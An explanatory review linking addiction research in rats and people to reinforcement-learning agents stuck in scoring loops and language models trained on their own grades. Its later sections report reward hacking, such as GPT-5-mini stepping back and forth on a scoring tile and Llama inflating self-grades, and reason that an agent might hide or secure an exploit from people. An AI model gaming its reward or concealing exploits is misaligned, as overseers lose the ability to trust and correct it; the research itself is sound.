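Most of these experiments have rats repeat the same movement hundreds of times, which tends to produce habits with any reward. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017), in *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, designed a task in which a fixed routine would not work. To reach the taking lever, a rat had to solve a different puzzle each day using a wheel, a second lever and a hole for its nose. One puzzle required four presses of the second lever, then two turns of the wheel. If the rat pressed a fifth time or poked its nose in the hole, it had to start again.

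The rats improved within each day, but even late in a session only about 45 per cent of their responses were correct. Over 20 such days they worked faster, although the puzzles were getting harder. They also took more cocaine and would press a lever more times for the same amount. Of the 15 rats that completed every test, the five with the most signs of addiction also came to accept stronger shocks. Injecting dopamine-blocking drugs into the nucleus accumbens reduced seeking, but injecting them into the dorsolateral striatum did not.

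So rats can develop many of the signs of addiction without a seeking habit. How much they planned is less clear. If a rat hadn't solved the puzzle after 10 or 15 minutes, its next response brought out the taking lever anyway, so it could eventually get the lever just by persisting. Singer and colleagues also ran their devaluation test only on rats that solved puzzles for food. Those rats lost interest when full, but nobody checked whether the cocaine rats would do the same.

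Even the standard two-lever task leaves many rats goal-directed. In *Assessment of Cell-Type-Specific Excitatory Synaptic Strength in the Dorsolateral Striatum*, Veros, Timm and colleagues (2026) trained 32 male rats on it, then spent 13 days teaching them that the taking lever no longer worked. They classed a rat as goal-directed if it then pressed the seeking lever at most 70 per cent as much as it did once the taking lever delivered cocaine again, and as habitual if it pressed at least 80 per cent as much.

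| Training | Goal-directed | Intermediate | Habitual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (22 rats) | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| Six extra days (10 rats) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Rats with extra training were more habitual, as Everitt would expect, but most rats with the standard training still took account of whether the taking lever worked. Veros and colleagues had also expected to find stronger connections onto cells of the dorsolateral striatum in the habitual rats, but they found no difference on the receiving side and only preliminary signs of one on the sending side. Some of the habitual rats also may not have fully learned that the lever no longer worked. On the last of the 13 days, the habitual rats still pressed it about 50 times on average, against 13 for the goal-directed rats, though this difference was not statistically reliable.

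The same animal can also switch between habit and choice. Root, Fabbricatore and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine*, trained 14 rats to press for cocaine when a tone sounded. Half then received cocaine together with a substance that causes sickness, while the others received the two on different days. After 30 days without cocaine, the rats went back into the chamber. For the first hour, without the tone, both groups pressed equally, which suggests habit. When the tone came on, the rats that had been sick after cocaine pressed less than the others. The tone apparently reminded them of the drug and of what had followed it.

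When Root and colleagues made cocaine available again the next day, the reminder no longer made a difference, and both groups took the same amount. Valuing the drug less affected the rats' behavior while they were sober and waiting for it, but not once they were taking it.

### Does cocaine damage planning in general?

Researchers have also tested whether cocaine makes an animal worse at planning for things other than the drug. Several experiments have found that rats exposed to cocaine or amphetamine form food-seeking habits unusually quickly, but in most of them the rats had only one lever and one reward. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016) gave 30 rats two levers, one for grain pellets and one for chocolate pellets. Twenty of the rats had received cocaine injections for 15 days, followed by about a month without the drug, and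 the other ten had received salt water.

When the rats had eaten their fill of one kind of pellet, all the groups preferred the lever for the other. The researchers then delivered one kind of pellet just as often whether or not the rat pressed the lever for it, which made pressing that lever pointless. After ten days, the rats that had received cocaine pressed it less than the other lever, while the rats without cocaine still pressed both about equally.

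The cocaine rats had therefore been quicker to notice that an action no longer made a difference. This is the harder of the two standard tests of planning, so the result is evidence against a general loss of planning. The study was small, though, and the effect was not equally clear at both doses on every measure. Halbout and colleagues also stress that the rats had not chosen to take cocaine and were working for food. Rats could plan well when working for chocolate pellets and still seek cocaine by habit.

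### Tests on people

In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Lee Hogarth (2020) collected 11 tests in which researchers reduced the value of one of two rewards. In some, smokers chose between tobacco and chocolate after smoking as much as they wanted. If addiction is a habit, drug users should keep choosing the devalued reward more often than other people do, and heavily dependent users more often than less dependent ones. Eight of the tests found no such difference.

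In the other three tests, the participants who seemed habitual also understood the task less well. For example, they were worse at reporting which picture called for which response. Hogarth suspects that they had lost interest in the task or had general difficulties with thinking, and that habit had little to do with it. This may be right, but it is only partly reassuring about planning, because people who haven't learned what their actions lead to can't use them to plan.

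Another test comes closer to measuring planning. In each round, a participant picks one of two symbols. The first leads to pair A 70 per cent of the time and to pair B 30 per cent of the time, and the second has the reverse odds. The participant then picks from the pair, and may win. Suppose someone picks the first symbol, gets pair B, and wins. A person who only repeats choices that led to a win will pick the first symbol again, while a person who considers where each symbol usually leads will switch to the second, because it leads to pair B more often.

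Hogarth found nine studies that used this task, mostly with people who were dependent on alcohol or drank socially. Four reported less planning or more repetition in drug users or in more dependent people. In one of the four, the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for how quickly participants could think. None of the nine checked whether participants had understood the layout.

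Hogarth also reviewed 15 animal studies of drug seeking under punishment. In 11 of them, the animals that persisted also valued the drug more on a separate measure, such as how many presses they would make for one dose. He concludes that persistence usually reflects a strong desire for the drug. The four exceptions include some work by Everitt's group, which had found persistence without any extra motivation. Because the tally counts small and large studies equally, it can show which way the evidence leans but not how strongly.

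Hogarth's own explanation of addiction centres on mood. In one experiment he describes, researchers let smokers smoke until they had had enough, then put some in a good mood and others in a bad one. The smokers in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, while those who reported that their mood had worsened chose it more. The smokers received no tobacco during the test, so they must have been acting on what they expected it to be worth. On this account, a person can sincerely plan to stay off a drug and then relapse without any failure of planning, because distress has made the drug worth more to them.

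Hogarth also objects that the rat experiments differ from ordinary drug use. Rats show habits mostly when they have a single lever and receive no reward during the test, and the habits tend to vanish when the rats have a choice or receive the devalued reward. People normally have alternatives and get the drug they seek. Everitt's examples show why this objection may not be decisive. A smoker who lights up after a meal, or someone who goes drinking after work without having meant to, has alternatives but may not consider them in time.

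In *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, Karen Ersche (2024) defends the habit theory against critics who, in her view, exaggerate the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) reply in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, taking a position between hers and Hogarth's. They argue that drug use itself can become a habit, especially under stress, while the person keeps a general ability to choose actions by their consequences. In an earlier article, *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (2024), they point out that the brain areas behind habits and deliberate choices overlap too much for a strict division.

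This middle position fits the rat experiments best. Root's rats switched from habit to choice when they heard a tone, and the highly trained rats did so when researchers inactivated one brain region. Neither result makes sense if addiction has removed the ability to choose, or if habit plays no part.

### A value that keeps rising

If people with an addiction often choose the drug because they value it so much, something has to explain why its value gets so high. A. David Redish proposed an answer in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). He started from δ, the prediction error that Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski had linked to dopamine. That error normally falls to zero once an animal fully expects the reward. Redish supposed that a drug such as cocaine also produces a surge of dopamine, D, by its direct action on the brain, and that no prediction can cancel it. The error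 becomes

δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The "max" makes δ the larger of the two quantities, so it can never fall below D. Suppose a meal and a dose of a drug are each worth 10, and no further reward follows either one. The drug's surge D is 2, and each experience adds half of δ to the predicted value, which starts at 0.

| Experience | Value of the meal | δ for the drug | Value of the drug |
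|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 2 | 12.5 |

The third dose raises the drug's predicted value to 10.5. Without the lower limit, the error δ on the fourth dose would be 10 − 10.5 + 2 = 1.5, and it would keep shrinking until the value settled at 12, so the agent would only somewhat overvalue the drug. With the limit, δ stays at 2 and every further dose adds 1 to the value. After 105 doses in total, the drug's value is 112.5, while the meal is still worth 10.

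An agent with these values could still compare its options correctly, respond to prices and find new ways to get the drug, even though it would give up almost anything else for the drug. Its error is in how much it has learned to value the drug. In that respect it resembles a robot that has written false points into its own memory but still chooses competently between its options.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that cocaine's predicted value keeps rising with use. After weeks of use, the rats studied by Singer and colleagues would work harder for cocaine but took no more of it when getting it required almost no effort. Rats would behave this way if the drug's predicted value had risen. But most of Everitt's rats gave up cocaine when it started to bring shocks, even after a long history of use. This fits less well, because an ever-rising value should make giving up less and less likely.

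Redish's model also makes a directly testable prediction. Suppose a rat has learned that food follows a tone, and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone. The rat fully expects the food, so δ is zero and the rat learns little about the light, an effect psychologists call blocking. If the reward is cocaine and Redish is right, δ is still D, so the light should gain value despite adding no information.

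In *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (2007), Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested whether cocaine produces an error that prediction can never cancel. They first taught rats that one signal went with cocaine, then presented that signal together with a second one. Other rats learned about the second signal without the earlier training. The earlier training blocked learning about the second signal, so cocaine evidently did not produce such an error.

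This is strong evidence against the lower limit in Redish's equation, at least for cocaine under those conditions. It doesn't rule out the milder version in which the drug's value settles at 12. In that version, the error also eventually falls to zero and blocking occurs, but the drug remains overvalued. A person who overvalues a drug by a fixed amount could still neglect a lot for it, particularly if the alternatives are poor or distant.

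### Unlimited heroin and unlimited cocaine

Different drugs affect an animal's care for itself differently. In *Toxicity associated with long-term intravenous heroin and cocaine self-administration in the rat*, Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to either heroin or cocaine for 30 days.

| | Heroin | Cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of use | Steady, rising over the first two weeks | Binges with short breaks |
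| Body weight | Kept up | Fell by up to 47 per cent |
| Grooming | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Deaths within 30 days | 36 per cent | 90 per cent |

The rats on heroin took it every day but kept eating and grooming. Free access to a powerful reward was therefore not enough to make them neglect themselves, though more than a third still died. The rats on cocaine look more like the ones that starved while stimulating their own brains. But cocaine also suppresses appetite and sleep directly, and large doses can kill by themselves. The cocaine rats' decline therefore doesn't show that they had lost the ability to plan, or even that they preferred cocaine to food the way the starving rats seem to have preferred brain stimulation.

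These rats also had little else to do. Halbout and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats with access to sugar as well as cocaine were less likely to become compulsive users. An animal that responds to a better alternative is still comparing its options. Experiments in a bare cage are therefore a poor guide to how far a drug controls behavior when other rewards are available.

### Resourceful days and short horizons

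The anthropologist Edward Preble and the economist John Casey studied heroin users in New York City in *Taking Care of Business* (1969). The users they described spent only a small part of the day enjoying the drug. They spent the rest raising money, often by theft, finding heroin of decent quality and avoiding the police. Preble and Casey rejected the idea that heroin use was an escape from life. Singer and colleagues cite this work, along with the psychologist Stephen Tiffany's remark that someone who has to find a new way to get heroin every day could never make the whole process automatic.

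Preble and Casey's account is good evidence that people can use heroin heavily and still be able to plan. It may not describe the typical user, since people who could no longer manage life on the street would have been harder to find there. It also concerns plans that mostly achieved their aim within a day.

In *Shortened time horizons and insensitivity to future consequences in heroin addicts*, Petry, Bickel and Arnett (1998) compared 34 people in treatment for heroin addiction with 59 others to see how far ahead they looked. When asked to continue a story about a person thinking about his future, the heroin users told stories that reached about nine days ahead on average, against 4.7 years for the comparison group. In a card game, the heroin users also drew more often from decks that paid well at first but lost money overall.

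The two studies are compatible, because a person with a horizon of nine days can still plan a theft, save some heroin for the morning or avoid a dealer who cheats, but will give little weight to a training course or to having a healthy liver in ten years. If a person discounts the future at γ = 0.9 per day, tomorrow's dose keeps 90 per cent of its value, while a reward a year away keeps practically none.

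Psychologists usually describe people's choices with a different formula, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly:

V = A / (1 + kt)

Here A is the size of the reward, t is the delay and k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 0.5 per day, a dose gives a reward of 30, and staying off the drug gives a reward of 100 ten days later. When the dose is available immediately, its discounted value is 30 and that of staying off the drug is 16.7, so the person takes the drug. Thirty days earlier, these values were 1.9 and 4.8, so the person sincerely planned to refuse.

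With a constant γ, this reversal could not happen, because waiting would shrink both values in the same proportion. A person who foresees the reversal can try to prevent it, as the woman with the electrode in her thalamus did when she asked her family to take her device away. A person can therefore have a short horizon in the moment and still make quite sophisticated plans beforehand. Hogarth's smokers suggest another cause of the same reversal, since a bad mood can raise the drug's value without changing how a person discounts the future.

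The link between addiction and steep discounting is real but not strong. Amlung and colleagues pooled 64 studies in *Steep delay discounting and addictive behavior* (2017) and found an average correlation of about 0.14 between discounting and the severity or amount of drug use and similar behaviour. Hogarth describes an experiment in which 127 student drinkers chose between points for alcohol and points for food. The students with more symptoms of alcohol problems chose alcohol more often, but delays to the alcohol deterred them just as much as they deterred the other students.

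It is also uncertain whether drugs cause the short horizon. Everitt reports that rats that were impulsive before trying cocaine were more likely to keep taking it later despite punishment. These rats also preferred small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones. In people, siblings of stimulant users who did not abuse drugs themselves were more impulsive than average, but less impulsive than the users. Some of the impulsiveness evidently precedes drug use, which may add to it. Circumstances matter too, since someone who expects to be in withdrawal by evening has good reason to focus on today.

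### Changing course when the results change

The clearest signs of damage appear in tasks where a rule stops working. In reversal learning, a person learns by trial and error which of two responses brings more reward, and then the experimenter swaps them. Long-term stimulant users learn the first rule about as well as other people but tend to stick to it after the swap. Everitt reports that a drug activating one type of dopamine receptor reduced this problem, so at least some of it is reversible.

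Everitt thinks long-term drug use causes much of this impairment. Stimulant users had changes in the front of the brain that their siblings did not share, which suggests the changes came after the drug use. But Hogarth says nobody has established whether such deficits drive addiction or merely accompany it. Poor reversal learning could also reflect boredom with the task. The case for direct harm is stronger for alcohol. Heinz and colleagues reject the picture of addicted people as automatons, but they accept that alcohol can poison the brain and leave people with cognitive problems that need treatment.

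People who are slow to abandon a rule that has stopped working have lost some of their capacity to plan, but far from all of it. Someone who is slow to notice that they have begun to lose at a card game may still quickly find a new drug dealer when the old one is arrested.

Addiction mostly spares the ability to work towards a goal and to find another way when one fails, at least when the goal is the drug. People with addictions often have a shorter planning horizon, though part of this difference was probably there before the drug use. In some people and with some drugs, long-term use seems to damage the ability to interrupt a well-practised routine and to learn that its consequences have changed.

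## Game-playing programs stuck in scoring loops

People with an addiction could plan before they took the drug, so researchers can ask what the drug changed. That question is harder to ask about the video-game programs that got stuck collecting the same points over and over, because most of them had probably never been able to plan. Researchers described the main cases between 2013 and 2018 and still return to them. In 2026, two researchers rebuilt the best-known one, a racing boat that went round in circles. Some current language-model agents, by contrast, exploit their graders and stay competent.

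### The boat that never finished

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

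The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It never finished the race, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than human players'.

Circling scored more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally, even though it looks like a breakdown. Suppose a course has 30 targets worth 10 points each. A boat that finishes earns at most 300 points. A boat that hits three reappearing targets every ten seconds has 300 after 100 seconds and can keep scoring. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is extra reward given along the way and intended to make a task easier to learn. Here it changed the best policy from finishing to circling. A perfect planner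 with a long horizon would have circled too, so we can't tell from the loop alone whether this agent could plan.

OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, letting people rate its runs, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. Each of these would change what training pushes the agent towards, but would not give it more foresight.

OpenAI's account does not mention a test in which the targets stopped reappearing. Work on other games suggests that a frozen copy of the agent would have done badly in such a test. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 altered versions of 16 Atari games and reports that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning struggle when the goal changes slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) expands this to more than 224 versions of over 33 games. Most of the changes make a game simpler,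 so a person should do at least as well as before. An agent that does worse on an easier game was probably relying on a shortcut that the change removed.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a boat race on a small text grid. The models earned visible points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measured whether they were really going round the track. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, ended up stepping on and off one arrow, and continued even though it noted in its written reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed laps, although the prompt mentioned no goal.

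Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible points. Models of every size they tried settled into the same loop, and a bonus for more varied output did not help. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the models never completed a full lap during training. The small gain in visible points from good laps may be another reason. The loop earned about 22 visible points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned only 24 with a nearly perfect hidden score. They estimate that about 50 visible points were possible, but if good laps earn 24, training would have favored them only slightly over the loop even if the models had found them.

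### Tetris on pause

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes an early program that did plan. It played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The program first used a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up, such as the score or Mario's position in the level. It then treated any rise in those numbers as progress.

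To choose its moves, the program kept 40 candidate sequences of button presses, each between 50 and 800 frames long. At 60 frames a second, the longest covered about 13 seconds of play. The program tried the first ten frames of each candidate on a saved copy of the game, ran all the candidates from each resulting position, and committed to the ten frames with the best prospects. Then it replaced the worst candidates and searched again.

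Murphy's program played Super Mario Bros. well but was terrible at Tetris, where the player has to pack falling blocks into complete rows. Murphy judged that it stacked the blocks worse than random play would, probably because each block earned a few points as soon as it was placed. The program never completed a row. Just before the next block would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused. It could press pause only because Murphy had used that button in his recording to get through the menus.

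The program made its important mistake earlier, while the pile was growing. Murphy saw a little sensible play as the screen filled up, which he thinks happened because some of the candidates now reached the end of the game, but by then it was too late. With a full screen and a reward that punished losing, pausing was the best move left, and a much better planner in the same position would also have paused.

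The same program also paused Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, but only temporarily. On its last life, with monsters closing in, it paused for about a thousand frames while it searched for a good move. When it found one, it unpaused and quickly killed three monsters, so the pause had evidently not damaged its search. In Tetris, there was probably no good move to find. If Murphy had removed the pause button, the program would have searched the other buttons and then lost.

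Murphy's program could also get stuck because it searched only a short way ahead. In the second level of Super Mario Bros., earlier versions had Mario jump onto a ledge to collect four coins. To get any further, he had to turn round and go back down, which looked like a loss, so he jumped against the wall until time ran out. This is similar to the robot that kept writing itself points when it could have driven to its charging dock, except that the robot had the dock's location, while Murphy's program had not searched far enough to find the way out.

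### A million points in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it with an evolution strategy. The method makes about 800 slightly different copies of a network, has each one play the game, and averages the 50 highest scorers to get the starting network for the next round.

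One of the resulting networks scored some points and then stopped advancing through the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to gain another, so it repeated the trick indefinitely. Another network completed the first level and then hopped about in a seemingly random way. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level, the platforms started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million.

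That bug is a borderline case between gaming and tampering, because the game's own scoring went wrong. But the network could only move a joystick, and it saw only the last few frames. Evolution had selected it for its total score over whole games of up to 25,000 steps, with no discounting. The training process therefore had a very long horizon, but the finished network could not look ahead and had only inherited moves that scored well.

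Chrabaszcz and colleagues then ran the same network 30 times, with up to 30 steps of doing nothing at the start of each game. It got a low score in 22 of the runs. This is similar to testing an agent by putting an obstacle in its way, and the network mostly failed. The bug may need very precise timing, so even a good planner might have failed to trigger it in some of those runs. But a good planner would presumably have noticed that the trick wasn't working and gone back to playing normally.

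The exploit probably didn't cause this rigidity. When networks were trained with the same kind of method on Seaquest, a submarine game, most of them dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. They were just as unable to change their behavior, even though they exploited no bug.

### A screen of random images

Some agents get stuck because of a reward that is meant to keep them moving. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for seeing things they had failed to predict. The reward at each step is the surprise

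r = −log p(what the agent sees next)

where p is the probability that the agent's own prediction model gave to what it then saw. (In practice they used the squared error of the prediction.) As the model learns a place, the surprise there fades and the agent does better by going somewhere new.

Rewarding an agent for surprise breaks down when something is truly random. Suppose a television shows one of eight channels at random each time the agent presses a button. Even a perfect model can only give each channel a probability of 1/8, so every press brings 3 bits of surprise, no matter how many times the agent has pressed before. A new room might bring 12 bits on the first visit, then 6, 3 and 1.5. From the fourth visit on, the television gives more reward than the room.

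Burda and colleagues created this situation in a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the last one. Agents that got a reward only at the goal never found it. With the curiosity reward added, they usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and a button for changing the channel, the agents learned much more slowly, but after long enough training, some still reached the goal consistently.

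Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, said in Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* that the agent sometimes left the screen, but only when its surroundings were somehow more interesting than the next channel. Similarly, the thirsty rats went back to drinking water when experimenters turned down the current. In both cases the reward from other options still affected behaviour.

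The fault lay mostly in the reward, and researchers had long known about it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. The agent then gets no reward for watching a random screen, because its predictions of the screen never improve. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes another solution, in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed neural network that always gives the same answer to the same image. With this reward, OpenAI's best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which earlier agents had rarely got far. Similar learning methods could therefore produce either an agent that explores or one that stays in front of a screen.

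### Snake with a drug

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce an addicted agent. They defined addiction as compulsively pursuing short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total. They used the game Snake, in which the player steers a snake that grows with every seed it eats and dies if it runs into a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gave more reward than a seed but made the snake grow much faster.

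The snake started with a length of 4 on a grid of 64 cells, so it could grow by 60. A seed was worth 20 points and added one cell, while the stronger of two drugs was worth 120 points and added eight. A perfect player could earn 1,200 points from seeds alone, but only about 900 from the stronger drug. Agents trained with either drug ended up with lower scores than agents for which the drug was worth nothing.

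It is doubtful that this shows addiction. The agents ate only slightly more of the drug than of the seeds, and the difference was not statistically significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents had got stuck in a mediocre strategy, which better exploration could fix. They had also derived a condition that guarantees addiction,

(k − 1)/γ > 60

where k is the value of the drug in seeds. At their discount factor of 0.9, the drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds. Theirs was worth six, which gives 5.6 on the left-hand side, although they write that it meets the condition. Addiction could still occur below that limit, but their proof doesn't predict it.

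There is also a more ordinary explanation. The figure of 1,200 points assumes that the snake fills the grid before it crashes. A clumsy snake that is likely to die soon may do better by taking 120 points now, and at γ = 0.9 a seed ten steps away is worth only 35 per cent of one it can eat immediately. The drug was also just a large reward, so an agent could learn its value correctly, whereas the drug in Redish's model produces an error that no prediction can cancel.

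The agents chose moves from a table of predicted values, one for each action in each situation. They had no model of the game to plan with. The drug was there from their first game, so it could not have taken away a skill they already had. Testing for damage would require training an agent on ordinary Snake, adding the drug, and later removing it.

### Why simple learners settle into loops

An agent that learns by trial and error comes to favor actions that have brought reward, and its estimates of the alternatives stop improving because it rarely tries them. Most methods counter this by making the agent act at random some of the time, but they usually reduce the randomness as training goes on.

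Suppose an agent has four possible moves and can escape a loop only by making ten particular moves in a row, none of which it currently prefers. If it moves completely at random, it makes all ten about once in a million attempts. If it follows its preferred move 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random, the chance of each escaping move falls to 2.5 per cent. The chance of all ten is then about one in ten thousand trillion, so in practice the agent will never find out what lies outside the loop. An agent that could work out the ten moves in advance could escape without relying on luck.

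Better exploration helps an agent only if something outside the loop earns more reward. It might have helped the Snake agents, but it would not have helped the boat, because finishing the race earned less reward than circling.

These agents also had no information about anything outside the game. The Q*bert network received images and a score and output joystick moves, and Murphy's program read 2,048 bytes of memory and pressed eight buttons. Neither could detect that a person might fix the bug or switch off the computer, and neither could have prevented it through the game's controls. Their failure to protect the source of their reward is therefore not evidence that an exploit makes an agent passive.

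An agent that understood its situation might circle the lagoon just as the boat did, for as long as that earned the most reward. If it expected OpenAI to remove the targets, it would also have a reason to hide the loop or look for another one. The boat's behaviour is weak evidence about whether such an agent would do either, because the boat lacked the ability to do so even before it found the lagoon.

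## Language models rewarded by their own grades

Most of the game-playing agents had no skills beyond the game they got stuck in. A language model can summarise an article or add two numbers before anyone trains it on a reward, so researchers can check whether it keeps those skills after learning to exploit the reward. Some of the clearest losses of skill come from experiments in which a model grades its own answers and the grade becomes its reward. Developers have reason to try this because human graders are expensive and people may not know the right answers to very hard problems.

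### Full marks for a bad summary

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about eight and seven billion adjustable weights. The models had three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary. Each model trained under three conditions:

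- **External reward:** the reward was the true score, and the model gave no grade.
- **Ignored grade:** the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the true score.
- **Self-grade:** the model's grade was its reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the training algorithm made the model's output more likely if the reward was above a running average, and less likely if it was below.

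When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. With an external reward, the true score was about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score. On summaries it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward, but already about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Some of that 0.55 may come from the measure itself, because a decent summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score. The drop in true score from 0.20 to 0.05 is better evidence that the model got worse at the task.

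Inflation was much smaller where the right answer was clear. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 with self-grading and close to zero or negative when the grade was ignored.

Mistral still got 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades. The simpler explanation may be that it could probably do single-digit arithmetic before the experiment, and 500 rounds of irrelevant reward did not erase that ability. Africa and Ting suggest instead that a capable model may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up, but a correct sum earned nothing by itself in this condition.

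### Why tampering always wins in the lemma

Africa and Ting also prove that an agent in this position should always tamper. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, tampering always earns 1, and an honest action earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Tampering at every step is then worth 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible reward. An agent that takes one honest step and then behaves as well as possible gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference between the two is

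1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

which is always positive. With γ = 0.9 and an honest reward of 0.2, always tampering is worth 10. One honest step followed by tampering is worth 0.2 + 9 = 9.2.

The gap of 0.8 is the same at every discount factor, so far-sighted and very short-sighted agents make the same choice. This follows from assuming that the agent can tamper in every state, whatever it has done before. Nobody can take this option away, so the agent never has to defend or hide it.

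Suppose instead that people remove the exploit after its first use, leaving only honest work, unless the agent has first spent one step securing it. The agent earns 0.2 during that step. Tampering at once is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while securing the exploit first is worth 9.2. With a γ below 0.5, tampering at once would still be better, so a long horizon matters once someone can interfere.

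The experiment matches the lemma in that every round was a fresh prompt and the model could always write a high grade. Llama had nothing to plan for, so we can infer little from its behaviour about whether it could still plan. Africa and Ting warn that a model with a better understanding of its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

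### A grader the model has to persuade

In other experiments, the model cannot write down its reward directly. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a small Qwen model solve school maths problems. They then showed the same model its solution and asked whether the answer was correct. The reward increased with the probability the model gave to "Yes".

With self-grading, accuracy at first rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, almost exactly as it did when Rentschler and Roberts trained on the true answers. Self-grading can evidently teach a skill as long as getting the answer right is still the easiest way to get a good grade.

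When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply but the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the grades from four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Giving the grader the true answer in 1 per cent of cases largely prevented it.

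Using one model as both solver and grader creates an additional problem, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls "always-yes collapse". A model with a separate grader has to change its answers to get more reward. If the same weights produce the answers and the grades, an update can instead raise the grades of answers the model already gives. Training with a separate grader can also fail. Rentschler and Roberts saw accuracy peak and then decline with two graders whose weights never changed.

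### Rewarding the most common answer

A model's reward can also come from agreement among its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. In the most demanding test, they trained it on about 17,400 competition problems.

Early on, the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps (updates to its weights), with roughly double its original accuracy on other tests. Then its accuracy collapsed just as its self-awarded reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with some incoherent text and the number 1, which earned full reward because all 32 answers agreed.

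He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why such training helps at first. In an idealised version, each update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a constant c. If p is the probability of that answer, the update gives

new p = cp / (cp + 1 − p)

If p starts at 0.4 and c is 2, the probability rises to 0.57, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91 over four updates. The model's accuracy on that problem goes from 40 to 91 per cent if its most common answer is right, but if that answer is wrong, the model becomes equally confident in a mistake. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the rest, the model just became more certain of its answer.

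He and colleagues also compared five ways of rewarding a model for agreement or confidence, and all five eventually failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Rewarding the majority answer led to a slower decline.

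| Experiment | When it failed |
|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, about 17,400 problems | Peaked at 400–600 steps, then collapsed |
| He and colleagues, small Qwen model with the most stable settings | About 1,000 steps |
| He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B without further training | By step 40 |
| He and colleagues, small Qwen model with 128 problems or fewer | No collapse in 600 steps |
| He and colleagues, small Qwen model with 512 problems or more | Collapsed within 600 steps |

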